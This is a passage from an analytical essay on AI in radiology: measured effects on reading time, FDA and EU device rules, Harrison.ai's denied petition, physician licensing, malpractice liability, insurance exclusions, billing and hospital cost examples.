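The software's alerts also came too late to have much effect on the queue. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of them arrived after the scan had been opened. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest the tool might have helped in other ways, such as acting as a second reader, but they also list staffing changes and long-term trends as possible explanations. Their current figures compare the periods before and after the tool was introduced, and the pandemic fell in between. They plan to use the tool's staggered introduction to estimate its effect.

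### Reading time

Direct measurements of AI's effect on reading time vary. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27%, but also a study in which a clot detector had not changed reporting times in an emergency department nine months after installation.

*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) shows how much AI's effect on drafting time can vary even within one city. It covers 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that introduced software for finding lung nodules. The researchers timed junior radiologists from opening the images to submitting a draft, and compared the results with those for CT scans of other body parts, which the software did not affect.

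At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, drafting a chest report took 9.2 minutes before the software, 8.5 in its first year and 6.6 in its second. Times for other scans hardly changed, so the software probably saved more than two and a half minutes a report by the second year. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, chest reports took about 0.9 minutes longer than the comparison predicted, which could be chance. That hospital had only one year of data, so it may have needed more time. Its chest reports were also faster to begin with (6.1 minutes), so it had less to gain.

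Across the two hospitals combined, the average time to report a chest scan rose by 0.86 minutes after the software arrived, but this figure is probably misleading. Anzhen, where chest reports took longer, supplied 21% of the chest scans before the software and 75% after it. The combined average could therefore rise even though Anzhen's radiologists were getting faster.

Detection software often saves little time because the radiologist still has to read the whole scan and also check the software's marks. If dismissing a false CAD mark takes five seconds, a radiologist would spend three to six hours dismissing the 2,000 to 4,000 marks for each extra cancer found. When the AI results open in a separate program, the radiologist also has to leave the images, find the patient again and return, dozens of times a day. The supplier of the clot detector gradually built it into the hospital's queue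 and image viewer. The Beijing hospitals needed about three months after installation before their software ran smoothly.

Doctors may also repeat the software's work even when it is right. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) reports what hospital staff said about software that checks X-rays to see whether a feeding tube is in the right place. An intensive-care doctor said, "I would still always look", because the doctor's licence would be at stake. Looking every time would lose much of the time the software could save. Others feared that colleagues would get lazy and not open the X-ray at all, which would remove the safety check.

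Drafting software is more likely to save time, because it does writing that the radiologist would otherwise have to do. In the Singapore test described earlier, drafts cut the median reporting time for a chest X-ray by nearly three-quarters. But radiologists deleted findings from the drafts far more often than they added missing ones, which is worrying given the evidence on automation bias. The drafts may have left out very little, or the radiologists may have overlooked what was missing, as Alberdi's readers overlooked unmarked cancers. The test measured only speed, so we can't tell from it which happened.

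### How many radiologists use AI

CAD remains the clearest case of mass adoption. By 2012, radiologists were using it on 83% of screening mammograms in the American registries that Lehman and colleagues studied. For AI more generally, about 60% of the participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had already used AI tools. That figure isn't reliable for the whole profession, because most participants came from remote-reading companies and the rest from a Vietnamese hospital group that was developing its own AI.

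The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they use the software. In the clot study, the AI processed every scan at a participating site once it was running there, so a survey would probably count all of the site's radiologists as users. Yet the typical radiologist moved the cursor over the image showing the suspected clot in only 32% of alerts. The radiologists who did this least (about 8% of alerts) rejected the software's positive findings as often as those who did it most (about 45%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suspect that the first group was ignoring the software and the second was checking it closely.

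## Rules on who may interpret a scan

The team that tested 227 radiologists recommended letting AI decide the X-rays it is confident about, if the law allows it. Two separate sets of American rules mostly prevent this. The FDA controls which software a company may sell and for what purpose. State and federal rules on medical practice control who may interpret a scan and sign the report. Relaxing one set would leave the other in force, and people who say regulation is holding AI back often don't specify which they mean.

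### How software gets onto the market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes (Federal Register, 2025). Class I devices need to meet only the general rules that cover every device. Class II devices must also meet special controls, such as performance standards or monitoring after sale. Class III devices sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and those controls would not give enough assurance that they are safe and effective. The FDA must approve each class III device, using evidence for that specific device, before it goes on sale.

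Most radiology AI is in class II and is cleared through the 510(k) process, in which the maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If nothing similar exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route instead. The FDA then reviews the product without comparing it to an existing one and, if satisfied, creates a new category with its own special controls. Makers of later products of the same kind can use 510(k).

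The FDA is not keeping radiology AI as a whole off the market. By the end of 2025 it had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 1,094 of them (76.5%) in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. All but 54 of the 1,430 went through the 510(k) pathway. Authorisations rose from about two a year between 1995 and 2014 to 331 in 2025, and new radiology products continued to arrive in 2026, including those from a2z and DeepHealth.

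Regulators have allowed software that works alongside a doctor. The maker of an assistive or triage tool can usually cite an earlier product with the same purpose. A program that issues results nobody checks has a different purpose, so its maker can't claim it is equivalent to a tool that advises a radiologist. Such a program is also riskier, because there is no radiologist who may notice a clot the software missed.

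The usual tests don't fit autonomous software, because they measure how much a program helps a human reader. The FDA's special controls for detection software call for evidence of improved reader performance. Makers typically provide it with a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. Current systems are therefore approved only to support a doctor's decisions, according to *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post from Rad AI, which sells reporting software.

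The Radiological Society of North America (2026) told the FDA that many models have to stay "locked" after clearance, meaning they can't be retrained, and that this can increase the risk to patients because scanners and patient populations keep changing. The FDA can approve updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be good enough. The society wants to make these plans compulsory, and wants both hospitals and makers to report drops in performance to the FDA.

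Some software does not need device review. Under FDA guidance from January 2026, anything that analyses an image is still a device. But a language model that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings, even one with a specific diagnosis, may not count as a device if a health professional reviews and finalises the text (Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*). Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, it would have. Drafting software, which seems the type of AI most likely to save radiologists time, therefore now faces a lower regulatory barrier when it works from text than when it works from the scan.

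The European Union sorts medical devices, including software, into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software whose output informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Private certification firms, called notified bodies, examine the evidence for products in the three higher classes. The maker doesn't have to find an equivalent product already on sale, which makes it easier to introduce something new. Vara's certificate to report normal mammograms without a radiologist covers 32 European countries, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

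### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. A company with one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have sold further products of that kind without applying again. A clearance for triage software would have covered only further triage software. In exchange, companies would have had to monitor their products in use and supply them only to sites that trained their staff. The company said in its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, that the affected categories made up about 15% of clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

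The petition's main argument was that American radiologists get narrower products than their colleagues abroad. Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that makers often cut a product down for the American market and seek clearance for only a few findings. Harrison.ai itself promotes systems that check for more than 100 findings at once, but its nine American clearances cover only 13 conditions on chest X-rays and brain CT.

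In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai also says that AI assists with only around 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. "This isn't a technology gap," it writes. "It's a regulatory one." The 1% comes from the company's own petition, and the article gives no comparable figure for other countries. Even if the figure is right, it is evidence against regulation being the only cause. The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 radiology devices by then, so hospitals must be making little use of many products they could already buy. Harrison.ai can reply that hospitals don't want dozens of narrow tools, which is plausible, and that broad ones would sell better, but then the usefulness of the tools is also part of the explanation.

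By law, the petition would have been granted automatically if the FDA hadn't answered it within 180 days, by about 20 April 2026. The FDA published the petition on 29 December and took comments until 27 February, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency denied the petition on 1 April.

Its 16-page reply, which Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, summarises, made several objections:

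- A clearance shows that one product is good enough, and doesn't show that its maker can develop the next one well.
- Detection and diagnosis software need different tests. One has to find a suspicious spot, and the other may only have to score a spot that the doctor has already found.
- Radiologists can't be relied on to notice the software's mistakes. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.
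- Companies would have decided for themselves what monitoring a product needed, and the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate their plans.

The third objection matters most for assistive AI, because the AI's safety depends on the doctor catching its errors. It is also well supported. In Alberdi's experiment, readers using CAD missed many of the cancers the software had not marked.

The FDA also reported that, over several years, it had put on hold every 510(k) application in one category of detection software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA took this as evidence that past clearance is a poor guide to future work, while Harrison.ai thinks it shows that the FDA expects too much. The statistic doesn't show which of them is right. By Carey's account, it covers applications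 that the FDA later cleared, so the holds delayed these products but didn't keep them off the market. Nobody knows how many companies removed findings from a product to get it cleared, and Harrison.ai wants the FDA to start counting them.

Most of the 48 comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America warned that radiology AI can fail unnoticed, since software that misses a finding still seems to be working. It also argued that, because of distribution shift, success with one product is weak evidence that the next will work. The American College of Radiology (2026) listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition, rather than rejecting the idea outright. One was that a company's experience with flat chest X-rays shouldn't exempt its software for three-dimensional CT. Its members also feared that the work of checking products would shift to hospitals,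 which aren't paid for it, and that small hospitals might not be able to do it. These concerns are reasonable given how few hospitals test their software now, even though radiologists also have jobs to protect.

The College and Harrison.ai agreed on one point, suggesting that the FDA could rely on tests of the software by itself and drop the slow, expensive studies of whether it improves doctors' readings. The College reasons that a user who can already read scans unaided doesn't need the software to be competent. But the experiment with 227 radiologists is evidence against dropping those studies, because an AI that outperformed most of the radiologists did not make them more accurate on average. A standalone test would not have shown this, so it is a poor test for software that a doctor will use, though it is the right one for autonomous software.

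Even if the FDA had granted the petition, software would not have replaced any radiologist as a result. The exempt products were for people qualified to interpret images without them. (In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced breakthrough status for software that drafts radiology reports, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), but a doctor's signature is a separate requirement.)

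### Who has to read and sign

Each American state requires a licence to practise medicine, and diagnosing a disease counts as practising it. New York's law, for instance, reserves diagnosing, treating, operating and prescribing for licensed people. The licence is for medicine in general, so these laws require a doctor but not necessarily a radiologist, and emergency doctors interpret X-rays every day.

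Federal rules for hospitals that treat Medicare patients are similar. A radiologist must supervise the X-ray and CT service but has to interpret only the tests that the hospital's own medical staff think need a radiologist's knowledge. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, the "radiologist or other practitioner" must sign reports of "his or her interpretations". Medicare's payment rules also require a physician to provide the reading itself, as Radiology Today (2015) explained. Under these rules, a hospital could let emergency doctors read more X-rays with AI's help and need fewer radiologists, but a doctor would still have to provide the reading.

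Mammography has much stricter rules. They appear in eCFR's *Quality standards*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Before reading mammograms independently, a physician must:

- hold a state medical licence
- have board certification in a suitable specialty, or at least three months of formal training in mammography
- complete 60 hours of education in the subject
- interpret at least 240 examinations under supervision, normally in the preceding six months

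After that, the physician must read at least 960 mammograms every two years and complete further education. Each report must also name the interpreting physician, according to UCLA Health's *Regulations and Standards*. These rules require only one qualified human reader for each mammogram in the country, and they don't prohibit that reader from using software. But a program can't replace the reader, however accurate it is, because it can't hold a medical licence.

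The rules require physicians to read a minimum number of mammograms but set no minimum time for each. In principle, a hospital could comply by having a doctor glance at AI-written reports and sign hundreds a day. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law, published on 24 November, that would close this gap for all clinical AI. A licensed professional would have to evaluate each patient's result before it reached the patient, with the power to reject it. Checking a sample would not count, nor would a review by someone with too many results to judge or too little time. Software without such a review would count as autonomous and could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. This would include a product that signs off normal X-rays by itself.

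Others want AI to hold its own licence. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model law under which states would license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI, with no human supervising each case. If a state took more than 90 days to decide, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation, is willing to see an AI system authorised for a defined clinical function if evidence supports it, but does not consider this a licence to practise medicine and rejects licensing AI as a physician in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

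State law is changing quickly, though not in one direction. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026). California's governor signed a bill that leaves professional judgment with clinicians but vetoed another on protecting clinicians who override the software (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). Even in Utah, which has gone further than most states in allowing AI in medicine, the medical licensing board recommended in April that a trial of AI that renews prescriptions be suspended, although a human practitioner still authorised every request at that stage.

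### A hospital chief who would replace radiologists

On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, an internist who runs New York City's 11 public hospitals, told a panel that the law was the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said, if hospitals were prepared to take on the regulations (Radiology Business, *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*). He suggested that AI could read mammograms first and radiologists could check only the abnormal ones. He asked the other hospital chiefs why they shouldn't push New York State to change its regulations.

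Changing New York's regulations would not be enough for mammograms, because federal rules would still require a physician to interpret the normal ones. Katz would also need a product that the FDA had authorised to work alone, and malpractice cover for it.

Another panellist, David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that when his hospitals' AI called a mammogram negative in a woman not at high risk, it was wrong about three times in 10,000. He later told a Becker's meeting that people had misrepresented his position. According to Rad AI, he said he had been talking about low-risk patients with an "essentially negative scan", which AI read as well as a radiologist and correctly 99.97% of the time, the same error rate he had given before. The clarification limits his claim to one group of patients and does not support replacing radiologists in general.

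A figure of 99.97% is also less impressive than it sounds, because so few women have cancer. If six of every 1,000 women screened have it, a program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time. Small differences above that level matter a lot. Suppose 10,000 women are screened, 60 of them have cancer, and software clears 5,800 of the mammograms without a doctor. The software misses about two cancers if 99.97% of those results are right, but about 12, a fifth of the total, if 99.8% are right.

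A study at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives some idea of which is more realistic. The researchers ran a commercial, FDA-cleared program on more than 30,000 mammograms from 2010 to 2019 and checked a cancer registry to see which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year (Imaging Technology News, 2025). About 99.8% to 99.9% of the program's negative results were right, about the same as for the radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). That is 10 to 20 errors per 10,000 negative results, several times Lubarsky's figure, though he was describing only lower-risk women.

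On standard digital mammograms, the program flagged 14% of examinations at its stricter setting and 41.8% at its more cautious one, while radiologists recalled 7.2%. If the program worked alone, many more healthy women would be called back for tests. Under Katz's plan, radiologists would read only the flagged scans, between 14 and 42 of every 100, before any woman was called back, so the extra alarms would take up reading time instead. The plan would achieve the saving he has in mind for this one task, if the missed cancers are acceptable.

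Radiologists replied angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The Doctors Council (2026), the union of doctors in Katz's own hospitals, asked its leaders to "value healers over algorithms". Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham compared the idea to a plane without pilots, and said he would choose a plane with pilots even if he knew the data (Diagnostic Imaging (2026)). His objection is about trust, since it would apply however safe the software was.

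Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned the savings. Radiology staff account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, he said, while it expects a yearly deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. He also thought the technology wasn't ready and expected lawyers, legislators and lobbyists to resist any change in the rules (AuntMinnie's *ARRS*).

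### Whether the rules or the evidence hold AI back

A lack of evidence is part of the obstacle to letting AI interpret scans, although Katz and Harrison.ai both treat the rules as the obstacle and the technology as ready. A company can get through the FDA's review by showing that its product works, but few have tried very hard to do so. Only about 5% of radiology AI devices had been through a prospective test. The FDA also hasn't always been too strict. It approved CAD for mammography years before large studies found that it didn't help.

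The licensing rules are a different kind of barrier, because evidence alone can't satisfy them. Even if a program found every cancer and raised no false alarms, a physician would still have to interpret each mammogram. Katz has a point here, because a requirement that made sense when only humans could read scans will stay in force until someone changes it, whatever the software can do. The people with the most expertise are also the ones whose work the requirement protects.

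The rules can also make the missing evidence harder to collect. A hospital may run software in the background and compare its results with the radiologists' reports, as the Los Angeles researchers did with old mammograms. This shows which cancers the software would have missed, but not what happens to women whose scans no doctor reads, or whether radiologists get worse at spotting cancer when they see only the flagged cases. Finding out requires a trial that American mammography rules don't permit in ordinary practice. Companies can collect such evidence in Europe, and after the refusal Harrison.ai asked the FDA to give more weight to data from abroad.

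## Liability, insurance and payment

Even if American regulators let software sign off on scans by itself, a hospital would still need to know who compensates the patient when the software misses a cancer, and whether anyone pays for a reading no doctor did. When a radiologist signs the report, it is fairly clear that the patient can sue the radiologist and that the patient's insurer pays for the interpretation.

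### Who pays when a reading is wrong

An American patient who sues over a missed diagnosis normally has to prove negligence. According to *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice*, a guide from the malpractice insurer Indigo, this means showing that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. Careful radiologists miss some tumours, so a patient whose tumour was missed has to show that a reasonably careful radiologist would have reported it. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, according to Mousa, and radiologists are frequent defendants.

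A hospital is usually legally responsible for the doctors it employs, and it can be negligent itself, for example by relying on software it never tested. The software maker is harder to sue. Makers of physical goods face strict liability, so they pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. American courts have historically not applied this rule to software, because they took "product" to mean a tangible object. Indigo thinks early AI cases point towards a broader definition.

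Makers of medical software have also long argued that responsibility lies with the doctor who uses it. They rely on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which presumes that clinicians can spot and correct a program's mistakes (Medical Xpress, 2009). The developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability for a death in Alabama because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The doctrine fits radiology AI badly because it makes radiologists responsible for noticing the software's mistakes, and the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition partly because radiologists can't be relied on to do that.

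Radiologists disagree about who should be liable when AI causes harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear the legal responsibility, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors who use an AI product as intended. It wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible when they require doctors to use a particular product, and wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. According to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the association argues that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from AI harm when they don't control how companies build the software or how hospitals install it. The association has an interest in this outcome because it represents doctors, but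 its point about control is sound.

If no doctor signs the report, there is no radiologist to sue, and the hospital and the software's maker may each blame the other. Rishi Seth, a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that makers disclaim responsibility for diagnosis, so a hospital using their software autonomously would have no settled rules to rely on. A contract can settle who pays for errors, as when the maker of an autonomous eye-screening system agreed to reimburse clinics for the system's mistakes.

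Without such a contract, some of the loss could fall on the patient. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases involving generative AI and divide the fault between the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the system and the system itself. A third of them put some of the blame on the AI. After being told that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, they moved much of that blame to the user and the victim. In many courts, a victim who is partly at fault receives less money. The cases were not about radiology, where a patient could hardly be at fault for a misread scan. In radiology, the blame would more probably move to the doctor or the hospital.

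### The European directive

European law will soon make software companies easier to sue. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. A company that sells AI under its own brand will be liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if it was not at fault, but not for purely financial losses (ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026)).

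The patient still has to show that the software was defective, which could be difficult because every test misses some disease. If a maker states that its program misses 5% of cancers, and it does, a woman whose cancer is among the 5% may have no claim. A program that fails on one brand of scanner, without any warning from the maker, looks much more like a defective product. The directive also leaves doctors open to ordinary negligence claims.

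The new rules will take effect gradually. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Makers of radiology AI might therefore hesitate to retrain an older model, even when that would improve it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are also divided over whether to bring back a separate proposal on liability for AI.

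### Why insurers fear repeated errors

Mousa writes that insurers worry one broken algorithm can harm many patients at once. Medical Independent (2019) was already warning makers of medical AI about "multiple serial claims" from errors in a single product.

Suppose an insurer covers a million readings a year and one in 10,000 leads to a claim, so it expects 100 claims a year. If hundreds of radiologists do the readings and err independently of one another, the total will rarely exceed 130. Suppose instead that one program does all the readings. In 99 years out of 100 it causes 50 claims, but in the other year a faulty update makes it miss a common sign of cancer, and 5,050 claims follow. The average is still 100 a year, but the insurer now needs enough money to pay 5,050 claims in a single year.

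The comparison slightly overstates the risk from software, because a hospital that monitors its results could find and stop a repeated fault well before the end of the year. Having a doctor sign also doesn't remove the risk completely, because if radiologists tend to accept the program's findings, they will repeat its errors. But an insurer can't set a premium without estimating how likely the bad year is, and there is little data for that. Models change monthly and many insurers track no AI metrics, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*.

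Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their cover. The insurer Berkley wrote an exclusion it calls "absolute", which removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" (National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*). The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another policy, which excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder. Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

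None of the three companies' exclusions is known to come from a malpractice policy, though they are often cited as proof that hospitals can't insure AI that reads scans. Berkley wrote its clause for insurance covering company directors, professional errors and the management of funds such as pensions. Verisk's forms apply to general business liability and product liability, so they matter more to a software maker than to a radiologist. They also apply only to systems "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition clearly includes software that drafts reports, but it might not include a program that only marks nodules. In July 2026 Verisk's head of liability did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI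 Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)).

Mousa quotes a malpractice clause that limits cover to readings reviewed by a licensed physician and calls such language standard, but doesn't name a policy that contains it. By contrast, Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that the company had "currently no exclusion for AI" and would still defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim. This reassures radiologists who use AI, but a hospital that let software work alone would have no doctor for the company to defend, and might be covered by neither its malpractice policy nor its technology policy. EPIC Insurance Brokers (2026) describes a similar gap for clinical software that helps decide when to discharge a patient.

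### Jurors and the radiologist who overrules the software

As long as radiologists sign the reports, AI can also change their own chances in court. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, who read about two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, one without AI and four in which the software had either found or missed the abnormality, with or without information about its error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give these results for the brain bleed:

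| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the abnormality. Here too, telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist when the AI had disagreed, presumably because it reminded them that software raises false alarms.

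A second experiment tested whether radiologists can protect themselves by reading the scan before they see the AI's result. All 282 participants read about the same brain bleed, which the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The figure was 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. That is roughly the same as in the first experiment when no AI was used, but the extra reading takes time that the software was supposed to save.

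Participants in these experiments judged a short written case without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out. But lawyers settle according to what they think a jury would decide, so jurors' attitudes matter in those cases too.

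Radiologists have an incentive to go along with the software's alarms. Suppose it flags a bleed that the radiologist thinks is an artefact. If the radiologist agrees with the software, the patient has another scan and the radiologist loses almost nothing. Correctly overruling it spares the patient that scan but earns the radiologist no reward, and a mistake would give the patient's lawyer a strong argument. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, says this encourages radiologists not to disagree with AI and leaves patients with the anxiety and cost of extra tests. The incentive might also help explain why radiologists in the clot-detection study overruled the software's alarms less often after the first year.

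The effect extends beyond scans and American juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. They varied whether the AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who followed it 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German physicians, from whom German courts draw their expert witnesses, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, following and rejecting its advice received similar ratings.

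Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation for radiologists refusing to use AI, because the law may well push them to follow the AI's advice. It better explains why hospitals keep a doctor in the process.

### Paying for the reading

American insurers pay for a doctor's interpretation of a scan. To claim payment, a hospital or radiology group submits a billing code that describes the service. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes, divides AI services into three types. Assistive software needs a physician to interpret and report its output, augmentative software sometimes does, and autonomous software does not. The association's example of an autonomous service is retinal imaging, which Medicare already covers, so insurers can pay for a reading done without a doctor.

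Insurers rarely pay extra for the use of AI in radiology. Ben West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, checked a random sample of ten AI imaging products and found that only one had a billing code, which providers could use only in combination with human labour. Providers earned nothing extra for using the other nine. Ten products are too few for a reliable percentage, but hospitals evidently often pay for AI without gaining any new income from it. Computer-aided detection was an exception for years because Medicare paid extra for it.

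A commenter on West's article objected that the rules may exist because the software doesn't work well enough yet. That could explain why insurers won't pay for autonomous reading, but not why useful assistive software earns no fee. The lack of a fee has more to do with paying for labour instead of results. A radiologist who uses software to find more cancers in the same time still earns the same fee for the reading.

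### A hospital's decision to buy

A hypothetical hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year. A radiologist reads each one in two minutes, about the median in the Singapore test. A radiologist who earns $520,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year costs $260 an hour, or roughly $300 with benefits and insurance. Each reading therefore costs the hospital $10, which is also the fee insurers pay it. An AI licence costs $2 per X-ray, or $100,000 a year.

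In the first case, the radiologist still reads every X-ray, but the software marks abnormalities, which saves 15 seconds per X-ray. In the second, the software signs off 30% of the X-rays alone, the highest share that ChestLink's maker suggests for primary care. In the third, it signs off all of them.

| | Radiologist reads all | Software signs off 30% | Software signs off all |
|---|---|---|---|
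| Radiologist hours saved | 208 | 500 | 1,667 |
| Value of those hours | $62,500 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Licence | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Result if insurers still pay every fee | −$37,500 | +$50,000 | +$400,000 |
| Result if they pay only for a doctor's reading | −$37,500 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

If a radiologist still reads every X-ray, the software has to save 24 seconds per X-ray to cover the cost of its licence. Even then, the hospital gains only if it can use the time saved. If it pays its radiologists the same salaries and they read the same number of scans, the hospital is $100,000 worse off.

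Without the radiologist, the financial result depends almost entirely on the fee. A hospital with a fixed budget and no fee per scan could keep the $400,000, which makes autonomous reading more attractive in a publicly funded health system. An American hospital that lost the fees would lose money however accurate the software was. The $400,000 also has to cover any extra legal risk, and one extra settlement of that size a year would use it up. The middle column slightly overstates the savings, because the software would sign off normal X-rays, which take less than two minutes to read.

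### Who keeps the savings

In 2026 some hospital leaders, most prominently Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, argued openly for replacing radiologists to save money. The purchase example supports part of their case. Saving radiologists' time benefits a hospital financially only if the hospital pays for fewer hours of their work or uses those hours for more paid scans. If the number of scans stays fixed, AI pays for itself only by replacing some radiologists' labour.

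Software can save money even if a radiologist still signs every report. If drafting software cut reading time from two minutes to 32 seconds, as in Singapore, the same hospital would save about 1,220 hours, worth $367,000. A hospital with vacancies could take the saving by leaving a post unfilled, without dismissing anyone.

Seth replies that radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs, so replacing them would save little and would shift risk onto patients. That share can still be a large sum. For example, 1% of Los Angeles County's $9.2 billion health budget would be $92 million. Seth's company sells reporting software to radiologists, so it has a financial interest in hospitals keeping them. The objection about risk is stronger, because a hospital that counts the saved salaries but not the cost of insuring the software will overestimate its gain.

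The hospital may not keep the savings. Many American radiologists belong to private groups that bill insurers themselves. If the hospital pays for the licence and the group's radiologists read faster, the group earns more per hour, while the hospital gains nothing except perhaps quicker reports. The software maker can also raise its price. In the third case above, with fees still paid, the hospital would break even at a price of $10 per X-ray, so a maker without competitors could take most of the $400,000.

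Insurers could also take the savings by cutting the fee once a reading takes less work, but device makers are proposing that Medicare cover more AI (Medmarc's *AdvaMed and CapView Propose Plan for Medicare Coverage of AI*). West thinks radiologists are in a strong position, because a competitor willing to take the legal risk of replacing them would still have to pay them in order to bill for the scan.

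## The rest of the job and the demand for scans

Radiologists could stay fully employed even if software read scans well and hospitals could use it legally and profitably. Many radiologists do a lot besides reading scans, and doctors may order more scans once reading gets cheaper. Hinton now gives both as reasons why his forecast failed. The other work protects some radiologists much better than others, and there is little evidence yet that doctors are ordering more scans for this reason.

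### A month in three Vancouver hospitals

The often-quoted figure that radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images comes from *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013). A trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at one academic and two community hospitals in the Vancouver area. The observer recorded about 154 hours of day shifts over 20 working days in October and November 2012 (Yee, 2013, *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*).

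| Activity | Share of the working day |
|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 36.4% |
| Choosing protocols and preparing studies | 12.7% |
| Image-guided procedures | 10.9% |
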